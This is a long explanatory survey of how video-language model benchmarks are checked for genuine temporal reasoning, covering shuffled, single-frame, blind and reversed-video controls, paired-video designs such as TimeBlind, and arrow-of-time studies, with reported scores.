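Both questions need many frames, because a single frame shows one item at most. But the model can count the items from shuffled frames, so only "What did she take out first?" needs the order. A large gain from using many frames is therefore not evidence that a model follows a sequence of events.

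In *Video-HOCA* (2026), a benchmark about physically abnormal events, Qwen3.5-122B did worse on every reasoning-heavy task with one middle frame than with 16 frames. Shuffling the 16 frames left its scores close to the original on two of the four tasks and clearly lowered them on only part of another.

### What each control leaves open

A blind score near chance shows only that the tested model couldn't get the answers from the text. Another model may do better because it knows more about how people behave or is better at spotting an odd option. A blind baseline is therefore a lower limit on how much the wording reveals about the answers.

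The single-frame score depends on which frame is used. Rahman repeated the opening frame in the main test, and checked the results with a middle frame because the opening one can show which event came first. Other researchers pick a frame at random, but a low score from a random frame doesn't show that no other frame would have been enough. For example, the Perception Test's question about the order of letters before a shuffle needs only one clear frame, which a random choice may miss.

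Shuffling doesn't always hide the order. Suppose a model gets three kitchen frames in random order: an empty pan with the hob off, a pan of milk with the hob off, and a pan of milk with the hob on. The frame with milk in the pan and the hob off shows that the woman poured the milk before turning on the hob. A model that can work out the sequence from the pictures will have a small order gain even though it understands the order of events. Timestamps also have to stay in place, because if they move with the frames, the model can sort the frames by time.

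A clock in the picture has the same effect. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated videos, measured order gains of 10.6 points for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 10.1 for Gemma-4-31B. The clips include an on-screen clock that remains readable after shuffling, so the researchers recalculated the gains without the questions that refer to it. The three models tested then gained 9.9, 8.9 and 1.8 points.

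Shuffling can also exaggerate how much a task depends on frame order. A shuffled video jumps about in a way that ordinary footage doesn't, so a model may do worse simply because the input is strange.

Order gain is also a net figure. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) writes it as

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ(ordered) − *c*ᵢ(shuffled)),

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose shuffling 300 videos makes 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. The order gain is zero, although shuffling affected 30 answers.

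### Early evidence from still pictures

These controls are older than the current models. Rahman traces the shuffling test to Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) and the single-frame test to Buch and colleagues (2022). *Video Action Detection* (2022) describes similar checks on systems that find actions in videos. The researchers replaced each video with copies of its centre frame to measure how much the systems relied on the scene, and played videos backwards to see whether frame order mattered.

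*TemporalBench*, a later benchmark of fine-grained events, notes that models given only text often did about as well as video models on older video tests. On two popular benchmarks, MSR-VTT and TGIF, models trained on still images reportedly outscored models trained on video.

### MVBench under the controls

The MVBench team designed its 20 subtasks to be unsolvable from a single frame. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost in Time*. Random guessing scores 27.3% on MVBench. GPT-4o scored 47.8% from one random frame and 49.1% from the video, a gain of 1.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.2% from the text alone and 60.5% from the video, and shuffling the frames lowered its video score by only 3.8 points.

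GPT-4o's tiny gain could mean it made poor use of the other frames. Tarsier-34B, an open-weight video model, scored 45.1% from one frame and 67.6% from the video, a gain of 22.5 points. Its order gain was only 6.4 points, and it scored 67.7% when the videos ran backwards. Seeing several frames does raise scores on MVBench, but seeing them in order raises scores much less.

Some of the questions have wrong options that a model can rule out without the video. In one Action Antonym question, where the model has to tell an action from its opposite, one option is to "remove something into something", which is impossible. Another is "not sure", which is never the right answer. Cores and colleagues trace such options to ChatGPT, which helped to write the questions for 11 of the 20 subtasks. With the text alone, GPT-4o scored 57.5% on Action Antonym and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.5%, compared with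 33.3% for guessing. Gemini scored lower, at 64.5%, when it also had the video.

Other questions can be answered from a single frame. In a Scene Transition question about a video that moves from a prison to a bus, one wrong option is "From work to the gym". Any frame that shows the prison or the bus rules it out. GPT-4o scored 84.0% on this subtask from one frame and 83.5% from the video.

Action Count has a simpler flaw. The correct answer is "3" for 90 of its 200 questions and "9" for only one, so a program that always answered "3" would score 45%. GPT-4o without the video chose "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%, slightly more than the 43.5% it scored with the video. None of the three open-weight models that Shin and colleagues later tested beat that 45% by more than two points.

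Removing the answer options doesn't necessarily stop models from guessing without the video. Cores and colleagues also examined three benchmarks in which models write their own answers and a language model grades them. One question asks which hand a person in black wears a watch on, and "left" is a good guess. On MSVD-QA, one of the three, Llama 3 scored 29.1% without any video when graded by GPT-3.5 and 51.9% when graded by Llama 3, a larger difference than many improvements to a model would make. Scores without video were much lower on Moment-Video's open-ended questions, so careful questions can prevent most of this guessing.

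### How TVBench changes the questions

Cores and colleagues then built TVBench, which has ten subtasks and draws on eight video datasets, including STAR and the Perception Test. Its questions follow fixed templates instead of being written by ChatGPT. The wrong options come from the same video or are the same for every question.

In Action Sequence, the question is always "What did the person do first?", and both options are actions that occur in the clip. A model that recognises the actions but not their order can only guess. STAR's own questions include two wrong options that such a model can eliminate. In Scene Transition, the options are the same two scenes in opposite orders, such as "From prison to the bus" and "From the bus to prison". Action Count always offers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each is correct equally often, so always answering "3" scores 25%.

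For questions that ask how many objects are moving when the video begins, the team also kept only videos in which ignoring "when the video begins" would lead to a wrong answer. They dropped MVBench's Episodic Reasoning subtask because some of its questions were about television series that a language model may know.

The table shows Tarsier-34B's scores on both benchmarks under each control.

| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
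|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Text only | 35.7% | 34.4% |
| One frame | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Frames shuffled | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| Frames reversed | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Frames in order | 67.6% | 55.5% |

The multi-frame gain is about the same on both benchmarks (22.5 and 20.5 points), but the order gain rises from 6.4 points on MVBench to 17.5 on TVBench. Multi-frame gains alone would not have shown this improvement.

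Reversing the videos lowers the TVBench score to below chance because the model answers according to the motion in the reversed video. If a sphere moves down and to the left, the reversed video shows it moving up and to the right, which is one of the wrong options. Tarsier-34B scored 48.3% on direction questions when the videos ran forwards and 4.3% when they ran backwards. A model that couldn't detect direction would have scored about 25% both times.

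The repairs work less well on Action Sequence. Guessing gives 50%, but Tarsier-34B scored 61.0% from a single frame and GPT-4o scored 62.1%. Both scored close to 50% without the video, so the frame must contain a clue to the answer. For example, it may show an object that one of the two actions has already moved. A score of 61% on this subtask is therefore not evidence that a model understands order.

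### TVBench scores in November 2026

In 2024, the best model on TVBench was Tarsier-34B, with 55.5%, and many others scored close to chance. Cores and colleagues updated the paper in November 2026 with 59 evaluations of 35 models. The table gives some of their results, averaged so that each subtask counts equally. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Direct answer | With thinking |
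|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 87.35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 86.82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 86.71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 82.59% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.74% | 79.09% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.48% | 74.91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.79% | 65.61% |

In the original study, 14 annotators labelled 400 of the videos and scored 94.8%. Gemini 4 Carbon is about 7 points behind them, and Tarsier-34B was 39 behind. The comparison is rough because the human sample came from a version with 2,654 questions, while the updated version has 2,525. The top three models are effectively tied. GPT-6.1 Sol is 0.1 points behind Gemini 4 Argon in the table but 1.1 points ahead if every question counts equally.

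Thinking raised the scores of the three open-weight models in the table by 7 to 14 points, but it doesn't always help. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 69.93%, below the 72.51% of the version that answers directly. Written reasoning also lowered localisation scores on short videos in *TimeLens*, perhaps because finding one event requires less comparison between moments than many TVBench questions do.

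The update gives no scores by subtask, so it doesn't show whether the new models are still weak at the same skills. In 2024, Tarsier-34B's scores ranged from 24.5% to 84.4% across subtasks. The table shows five of the ten subtasks.

| Subtask | Chance | Tarsier-34B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sequence | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Action Localization | 25.0% | 58.1% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
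| Action Count | 25.0% | 31.7% | 33.5% | 32.6% |
| Object Shuffle | 33.3% | 32.1% | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Egocentric Sequence | 25.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% |

After correction for guessing, Tarsier-34B's accuracy was 63% on the Action Sequence questions, 44% on the localisation questions and 9% on the counting questions. All three models were also at or near chance on Object Shuffle (the cups game) and on Egocentric Sequence, in which a model has to choose the correct order of steps in a first-person video.

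The 2026 averages limit how poorly the newest models can be doing on individual subtasks. If Gemini 4 Carbon were perfect on eight subtasks and guessed on Action Count and Egocentric Sequence, it would average 85%. If it guessed on Action Count and Object Shuffle instead, it would average 85.8%. Its actual average is higher than both, so it must do better than chance on at least two of the three subtasks on which the 2024 models failed.

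Cores and colleagues didn't repeat the shuffling control on the new models. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, ran it on two small open-weight ones, without thinking, using 2,205 of the TVBench questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.1% with the frames in order, 37.6% with them shuffled and 28.9% with them reversed. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9%, 41.2% and 31.9%. Under these conditions, both models' TVBench scores still depend on frame order.

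Nobody has published the same test for the models that score above 80%. The test matters more for them, because a model that reasons at length may be able to put shuffled frames back in order. If Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 60% after shuffling, that could mean that the questions leak their answers or that the model worked out the original order.

The set-up also affects these scores. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.1% in Cores and colleagues' test, which allowed 512 frames, but 56.1% in Luan and colleagues' test, which used at most 64 frames at reduced resolution. The tests also used different questions, which probably explains some of the gap.

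### Sorting the questions of seven benchmarks

The average gain from showing frames in order doesn't show which questions in a benchmark need that order. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, therefore built VBenchComp, a procedure that sorts individual questions by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer them under the control conditions.

A question is answerable from text if both models get it right without the video. The other questions are tested with the frames in order and in two shuffled orders. A question is robust to shuffling if both models get it right in all three orders. It depends on order if at least one model is right with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling. All other questions go into a remainder, including those that neither model can answer.

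| Benchmark | Questions | Answerable from text | Robust to shuffling | Dependent on order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.2% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
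| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

In every benchmark, fewer than a quarter of the questions depended on order. Even in the Perception Test, which uses specially filmed videos, shuffling the frames left twice as many answers correct as it made wrong.

The shares are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on two models. If both models guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 34% chance that at least one will be right with the frames in order and wrong after a single shuffle, which makes the question seem to depend on order. LVBench has the largest share of order-dependent questions but also the largest remainder, so it probably contains many questions on which the two models were guessing. The method can also miss order-dependent questions, because any that were too hard for both models in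 2025 went into the remainder.

Sorting questions by whether they depend on frame order can still show differences that an overall score hides. On the Perception Test, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 87.9% on the questions robust to shuffling and 60.8% on those that depended on order. Part of that gap comes from the sorting method, since questions count as robust only if two strong models always answered them correctly.

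On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B overall by 65.8% to 61.8%, but lost by 37.8% to 46.7% on questions that depended on order. Feng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-VL has a stronger language model but is weaker at temporal reasoning. But EgoSchema has only 45 order-dependent questions, so the difference is 17 correct answers against 21. LLaVA-Video-7B also led by 60.8% to 49.7% on the 3,117 order-dependent questions in the Perception Test, which is much better evidence for the same conclusion.

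### Preferences for certain answer options

The chance level assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options. Loginova and colleagues tested this assumption on three older video models by making all the frames black, deleting the question, leaving the options blank or making every option identical. A model with no preference for any position should then choose each one about equally often.

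Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option and rarely chose any after the third. SeViLA spread its answers almost evenly on most of the damaged versions of NExT-QA. These preferences aren't absolute, since a model chose a position it usually rarely chose more often when Loginova and colleagues moved the right answer there.

A model's preference for one answer letter can raise or lower its score, depending on how often that letter is correct. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* uses 105 four-option questions, of which 33 have C as the right answer and 19 have A. Without any video input, a model that always answered C would score 31.4%, and one that always answered A would score 18.1%.

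Loginova and colleagues also developed a correction. They use the damaged questions to estimate how likely the model is to choose each position without good reason, then divide its probabilities on the real questions by these estimates. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% on damaged questions, and 30%, 45%, 15% and 10% on a real one. Without the correction, it chooses the second option. Dividing gives 1.5, 0.9, 0.75 and 1.0, so the corrected choice is the first.

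The correction raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on STAR from 34.7% to 37.5% and left SeViLA's almost unchanged. Position preferences therefore explain a few points of a weak model's score, far less than the hints in the wording of MVBench do. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), a study of whether models can track characters through long videos, found that models still have default answer letters, which differ from one model to another. This makes blind baselines harder to compare, because two models given no video can score differently just by favouring different letters.

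### Whether the questions or the models are at fault

*WeaveTime* (2026), a paper on models that process video as it arrives, treats insensitivity to shuffling as a fault. It calls this "Time-Agnosticism", the tendency to handle a video as an unordered bag of evidence. Shuffling barely harmed the performance of the model it tested, and improved accuracy on several tasks, including some explicitly about time. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of another model kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after shuffling.

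If shuffling the frames doesn't change a model's answers, the questions may be responsible rather than the model. The colour of a pan, for example, doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a model asked about it is right to give the same answer after shuffling. Such a question should not be presented as a test of temporal reasoning.

Luan and colleagues define precisely when a set of questions needs frame order. If there are two possible answers, such as "speeding up" and "slowing down", the set needs order when every unsorted pile of frames is equally likely under both. The pile then contains no information about which answer is right, so a model that sees only the pile cannot do better than always choosing the more common answer.

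One way to keep the unordered frames from revealing the answer is to include every clip twice, once forwards and once backwards. A car that speeds up in one version seems to slow down in the other, but both versions contain the same frames. If clips of accelerating cars were shorter, for example, a model could learn that short clips mean "speeding up" without using the order of the frames.

Tarsier-34B's order gain was nearly three times as large on TVBench as on MVBench, so a good part of its insensitivity to frame order on MVBench came from the questions. The effect of shuffling can also vary within a benchmark. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames for 1,000 questions about brief events in Moment-Video, Qwen3.6-27B's overall accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Its accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions but barely changed on questions that depend on whether an event is visible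 (28.9% to 29.6%).

Testing different models on the same questions shows that some models are also at fault. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of errors in video models, includes questions whose answers depend on frame order. It measures sensitivity on the questions that a model first answered correctly, and a score of 0 means that shuffling or reversing the frames never changed the model's answer. Several open-weight models scored 0 on the questions about facts, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.34 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.72. Since the questions were the same, the models that scored 0 must have been ignoring the order.

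Luan and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence, because it changes what the model has learned while keeping the questions fixed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 computer-generated clips designed to satisfy their condition as closely as possible, then tested it on TOMATO, a benchmark about motion. Its accuracy with ordered frames rose from 32.1% to 54.6%. With shuffled frames, it rose only from 23.3% to 25.6%, so the order gain grew from 8.8 to 29.0 points. The TOMATO questions therefore already depended on frame order, which the original model had mostly failed to use. A copy trained on the same clips with their frames shuffled gained only 4.3 points on TOMATO.

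Too few frames can also make a model seem insensitive. *Accuracy Without Grounding* tested this on 100 temporal reasoning questions from Video-MME by comparing accuracy on the real video and on a black screen. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 frames per second didn't consistently widen the gap for any of the eight models. The Qwen2.5-VL models gained between 13 and 29 points from the real video at every rate. A test of 100 questions can't detect a change of a few points, but missing frames were evidently not the main problem.

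A benchmark can reduce the ambiguity by publishing all three controls. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that accuracy on a sound test of understanding space and time should fall to near chance under each control. Its benchmark, DyBench, groups questions in pairs and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly. Random guessing earns 13.3%. The model the researchers trained scored 58.1% with the full video, 13.2% with shuffled frames, 7.4% with one frame and 1.1% with the text alone. TimeBlind meets the same standard, since Li and colleagues report that GPT-5 got full credit on only 1.5% of its video pairs from one frame and 3.0% from shuffled frames.

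Paired scoring pushes some of these scores below chance. Without the video, a model tends to give the same answer to the same question. If the two videos in a pair have different answers, the model gets one right and one wrong, and the pair scores zero.

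## Matched and reversed videos

The control experiments remove part of a video and measure how far accuracy falls. Researchers can also build the control into the test by using matched pairs of videos, which show the same objects and setting and differ only in what happens over time.

Suppose a test-maker films a woman opening a fridge and then, from the same spot, films her closing it. A frame of the half-open fridge could come from either video, so a model that relies on that frame will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. The wording of a question can still favour one answer, so the test-maker asks the same questions about both videos and words them so that each has opposite correct answers for the two videos.

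| Question | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Does she open the fridge? | Yes | No |
| Does she close the fridge? | No | Yes |

A model that always answers yes gets two of the four questions right. So does a model that assumes the fridge is opening in both videos, because it answers both questions correctly for the first video and incorrectly for the second. Except by luck, a model must tell the videos apart to get all four right.

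The single-frame shortcut disappears completely only if both videos contain the same frames. If the videos show the same two events in opposite orders, a frame from between the events can still reveal the order. Playing a video backwards guarantees identical frames, but the reversed video may look strange.

### TempCompass, an early version

For *TempCompass* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues edited stock footage in three ways. They reversed clips for questions about direction and about how an object changes. If the original shows ice cream melting, a model that answers "melting" because ice cream usually melts will be wrong about the reversed version. For questions about speed, they sped up or slowed down a copy of the clip and placed it above or below the original in the same frame. For questions about the order of events, they joined two clips in both possible orders.

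The benchmark has 410 videos and 7,540 test items in four formats: multiple choice, yes/no, choosing between two captions, and writing a caption. VideoChat2 had the best average on the multiple-choice questions in 2024, at 51.1%, and SPHINX-v2, a model for still images, scored 50.9%. Random guessing scored 29.9% and people scored 97.3%. VideoChat2 scored 88.5% on questions about actions but only 36.4% on direction and 40.7% on event order.

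None of the three editing methods applies to the action questions, which models in Rahman's study also often answered from blank pictures. The edited videos do make a difference for other questions. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) played the videos of several benchmarks backwards but kept the original answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 17 points on TempCompass but only 2 on NExT-QA, an older benchmark without matched pairs of videos.

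TempCompass joins clips in both orders, but the opening frame still reveals which event came first, as Rahman found. The benchmark also scores each question separately, so a model that gives the same yes/no answer to both videos in a pair gets half the credit without distinguishing them.

### How TimeBlind works

TimeBlind removes the second weakness by giving a model credit only if all four of its answers about a pair are right. Each set of four trials is called an instance, and the benchmark has 600 instances. The model sees one video and one question at a time. Instance accuracy is the share of instances the model solves, which is (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% for random guessing.

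Li and colleagues had GPT-5 write descriptions of the two videos along with the questions. In one pair of descriptions, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one and slows down in the other. The team then filmed 57.7% of the videos, took 24.0% from the internet and made 18.3% with simulation software. Two reviewers checked each instance independently, and the team kept it only if both approved every question and video. The videos average 8.5 seconds.

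GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, which could have given it an advantage, so the team also tested three models on 50 instances that people had written. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on these and 46.3% on the main set, and the three models ranked in the same order on both.

The instances fall into three groups of about equal size. The first is about what happened, such as whether a man opened or closed a door. The second is about how it happened, such as whether he did so quickly or slowly, or gently or forcefully. The third is about how events relate, such as whether a person picked up a book and a cup at the same time or one after the other.

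### Ordinary accuracy and instance accuracy

The table gives four scores for some of the systems that Li and colleagues tested. The two middle columns give the share of questions that a model answered correctly for both videos and the share of videos for which it answered both questions correctly.

| | Single answers | Question right for both videos | Video right on both questions | Instance accuracy |
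|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 66.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 41.0% | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 38.1% | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 9.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro gets 76.2% of the single answers right but fully solves only 48.2% of the instances. Li and colleagues take this gap as a sign that shortcuts inflate ordinary accuracy. But much of the gap comes from guessing between two options. The usual correction for guessing turns 76.2% into *k* = 52.4%, which is close to the instance accuracy.

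Gemini's mistakes also cluster in certain instances. If each answer had an independent 76.2% chance of being right, Gemini would solve 0.762⁴ = 34% of the instances. It solves 48%, so it handles some instances reliably and fails on others. Its ordinary accuracy could be the same if it were slightly unreliable on every instance.

Every model scored lower for questions than for videos. A model that can't tell two videos apart, but treats a fridge opening and a fridge closing as mutually exclusive, will get one video entirely right and the other entirely wrong, scoring 50% for videos and 0% for questions. The gap suggests that models often answer consistently while treating both videos alike.

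The two best models are effectively tied, since a gap of 1.9 points is well within the margin of error. Luan and colleagues count only 280 distinct video pairs among the 600 instances, so some pairs appear with several sets of questions. Answers about the same pair are likely to be right or wrong together, so the true margin is wider than the four points that 600 independent instances would give.

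### What happens when GPT-5 gets less, or more

Li and colleagues ran the three standard controls on GPT-5.

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full video at one frame per second | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Frames in random order | 49.6% | 3.0% |

Under each control, GPT-5 got about half of the single answers right, as it would by guessing. The paired design therefore removed nearly all the clues that this model could have used without knowing the order of events. The shuffled-frame result is especially informative because GPT-5 still had every frame.

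Sampling more frames raised accuracy much less than removing information lowered it. At five frames per second, GPT-5's instance accuracy rose to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 56.2%, the best result overall but still 42 points below people. At ten frames per second, all the models tested at these rates scored lower again, with Gemini falling to 49.7%. One frame per second is evidently too sparse for some clips, but missing frames account for only a small part of the gap between models and people.

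Longer reasoning also helped GPT-5 only a little. On a random 30% of the data, its thinking mode raised instance accuracy from 46.7% to 50.0%, a gain of about six instances out of 180 that could be noise. Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 25.6% to 36.1%, which suggests that some open-weight models extract more visual information than they use when answering directly.

### Speed, force and direction

Models did worst on the properties of events, such as speed and force. GPT-5 scored 58.3% on events, 32.4% on their properties and 48.4% on relations between events. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.5% on events, 37.3% on properties and 58.3% on relations. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 45.1% on events and 12.7% on properties.

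The finer categories are too small for firm comparisons. Gemini scored 57.1% on speed and GPT-5 21.4%, but the published percentages imply only 28 speed instances, of which Gemini solved 16 and GPT-5 solved 6. GPT-5 solved 3 of the 18 force instances. The largest property category is direction, such as whether a person moves towards the left or right of the picture. GPT-5 solved 28 of its 70 instances and Gemini solved 17.

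Li and colleagues also acknowledge that judgements about the force and size of a movement can be subjective. But their reviewers agreed on 93.4% of the instances about properties, compared with 95.6% for events, so disputed labels can't explain scores as low as 32%.

### Newer models on TimeBlind

Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, and the flagship models of late 2026 probably do better on TimeBlind, as they do on TVBench. But TVBench scores each answer separately, so a TVBench score cannot substitute for a TimeBlind result.

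Luan and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, a small, newer open-weight model, scored 25.0% on TimeBlind before training on their computer-generated motion clips and between 42% and 43% afterwards. They had not used TimeBlind in designing the training, so the improvement is good evidence that what the model learned carries over to real videos. The trained model scored close to GPT-5, although the two research teams sampled frames differently.

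### People judging the direction of time

In other tests, a model has to classify a video as running forwards or backwards. It must detect the motion, such as a splash shrinking to a point, and then use the fact that splashes normally grow. In the fridge example, detecting the motion is enough, because opening and closing are both normal.

People often mistake reversed videos for ordinary ones. In *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow* (2023), Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa showed ten people 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes, each once forwards and once backwards, on different days. The participants pressed a button as soon as they had decided which way a clip was running. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the ordinary ones, so they tended to assume that a clip ran forwards.

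All ten people judged 66 of the clips correctly in both directions, but on another 63 they were right no more than half the time. The easy clips tended to show people or vehicles moving forwards, objects falling, particles spreading out, or hands dividing or adding material. Many of the hard ones showed back-and-forth motion, which looks much the same whether the clip is played forwards or backwards.

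People quickly noticed obvious reversals. In one clip, a boy lifts a bucket and slams it into a puddle. Participants took 0.9 seconds on average to recognise the reversed version, but 2.3 seconds to decide that the original was running forwards. Reversed motion can show immediately that something is wrong, whereas viewers of an ordinary clip can only gradually rule out a reversal.

### Models judging the direction of time

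Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, gave the same task to vision-language models. They left out back-and-forth motion and kept 212 clips on which people had largely agreed, for a total of 424 videos including the reversed versions. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 did best with the standard set-up, scoring 60.1%, compared with 89.2% for people.

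The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and the separate scores for each direction that Matta and colleagues report.

| | Overall | Forward clips right | Reversed clips right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | about 97% | about 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 96% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 90% | 16% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 52.1% | 22% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3% | 86% | 12% |

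GPT-5 recognised forward clips about as well as people did, but only because it answered "forward" almost every time. Cosmos-Reason1, an open-weight model whose training included many reversed clips, was biased towards answering "reversed". With 424 videos, the margin of error is nearly five points either way, so the scores in the bottom three rows are consistent with guessing.

Matta and colleagues chose clips that participants in the earlier study had found clear, which raises the human score. But those participants were answering as fast as they could, which lowers it. Neither effect is likely to account for the 29-point gap.

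Matta and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% with all 30 frames per second, hardly better than its 60.1% with four. Four solved examples raised GPT-5's accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by about 4.5. Telling the models to reason for longer didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% at its lowest reasoning setting, the best result in the study, and 58.7% at its highest.

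In one reversed clip of an arm-wrestling match, a man's arm starts almost pinned to the desk and then rises. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the rising arm and concluded that the clip was running backwards. Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the match and described how one normally unfolds, but it missed the arm's motion, found no sign of reversal and answered "forward".

Direct training also failed. Matta and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on up to 5,000 clips labelled "forward" or "backward". The models answered "backward" more often, but their accuracy stayed near 50%.

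### Captions for reversed videos and a training remedy

Xue and colleagues built AoTBench, which has three tests of whether models can recognise the direction of time in videos. In the first, a video contains a clip and its reversal, separated by two seconds of black, and the model must identify which runs backwards. In the second, the model matches videos with captions describing actions such as installing a light bulb and removing it. The third consists of 1,800 questions from older benchmarks, chosen because models' answers changed a great deal when the video ran backwards.

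On the first task, most of the open-weight models gave the same answer whatever the video, so they scored 50.0% on one set of clips and 51.6% on another. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%. When choosing the right caption for a video, GPT-4o scored 69.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6%. These models, from 2024 and early 2025, are therefore somewhat better at describing a change than at judging whether it runs in the natural direction.

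Xue and colleagues then developed a training method called ArrowRL. The model answers a question about the original video several times and also answers it once for the reversed video. Each answer to the original earns the reward

*r* = *f* + α(1 − *s*).

Here *f* measures how well the answer matches the correct one, *s* measures how similar it is to the answer for the reversed video, and α is 0.5. If two answers both have *f* = 0.8, their rewards depend on *s*. One has *s* = 0.9 because it would fit either video, so its reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. The other has *s* = 0.2, so its reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The reward is therefore higher for "placing cheese on a board" than for the vaguer "arranging cheese".

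Some questions, such as one about the colour of the board, should have the same answer whether the video plays forwards or backwards. The method therefore drops the second part of the reward when the answer for the reversed video is close to the correct one. Yu and colleagues later used a similar reward for localisation.

The training raised Qwen2-VL-7B from about chance to 69.1% and 72.6% on the two sets of clips in the first task. The other two models gained only 1 to 6 points. On this task, the models earned no reward for answering differently when the video was reversed, so these gains must come mainly from the other part of the training, which included about 1,100 examples of the task itself. When Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the reversal reward, it scored 59.2% on one set of clips, compared with 54.8% with the reward.

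The reversal reward did help with captions and with questions from older benchmarks. On those questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.6% before training, 52.3% after training without the reversal reward and 58.8% after training with it. The model also improved on Vinoground, a separate benchmark of paired videos and captions, where the share of pairs it solved completely rose from 16.4% to 27.2%.

The success with Qwen2-VL-7B seems to conflict with Matta and colleagues' failure to train the same model, but the two studies used different tasks and training methods. A model that sees a clip and its reversal side by side only has to compare them, while a model that sees one clip must compare it with its knowledge of how such events usually go. The studies don't show which difference mattered.

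### REVEAL: events that break the expected course

In the tests so far, the question hints at what to look for. One of the wordings in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026), "What is the arrow of time of this video?", reveals that the video may be running backwards. A model gets no such hint when someone uploads a video and asks for a description.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) presents five stress tests, together called REVEAL. One tests for what the researchers call temporal expectation bias. They altered ordinary videos and checked whether models described what the videos showed or what normally happens. A reversed clip of a melting candle shows the candle re-forming, but a model described it as melting.

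The main version of this test alters either the picture or the timing of a video. Picture changes include adding a colour tint, visual noise or a car pasted into the scene. Timing changes include playing the video backwards, shuffling five seconds of frames or cutting out at least eight seconds. The model first describes the video, then answers "Are there any anomalies present in the video?", and finally gets a more specific question. For timing changes, this question mentions reversed motion, shuffled frames and abrupt cuts as examples.

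| | Changes to the picture | Changes in timing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% |

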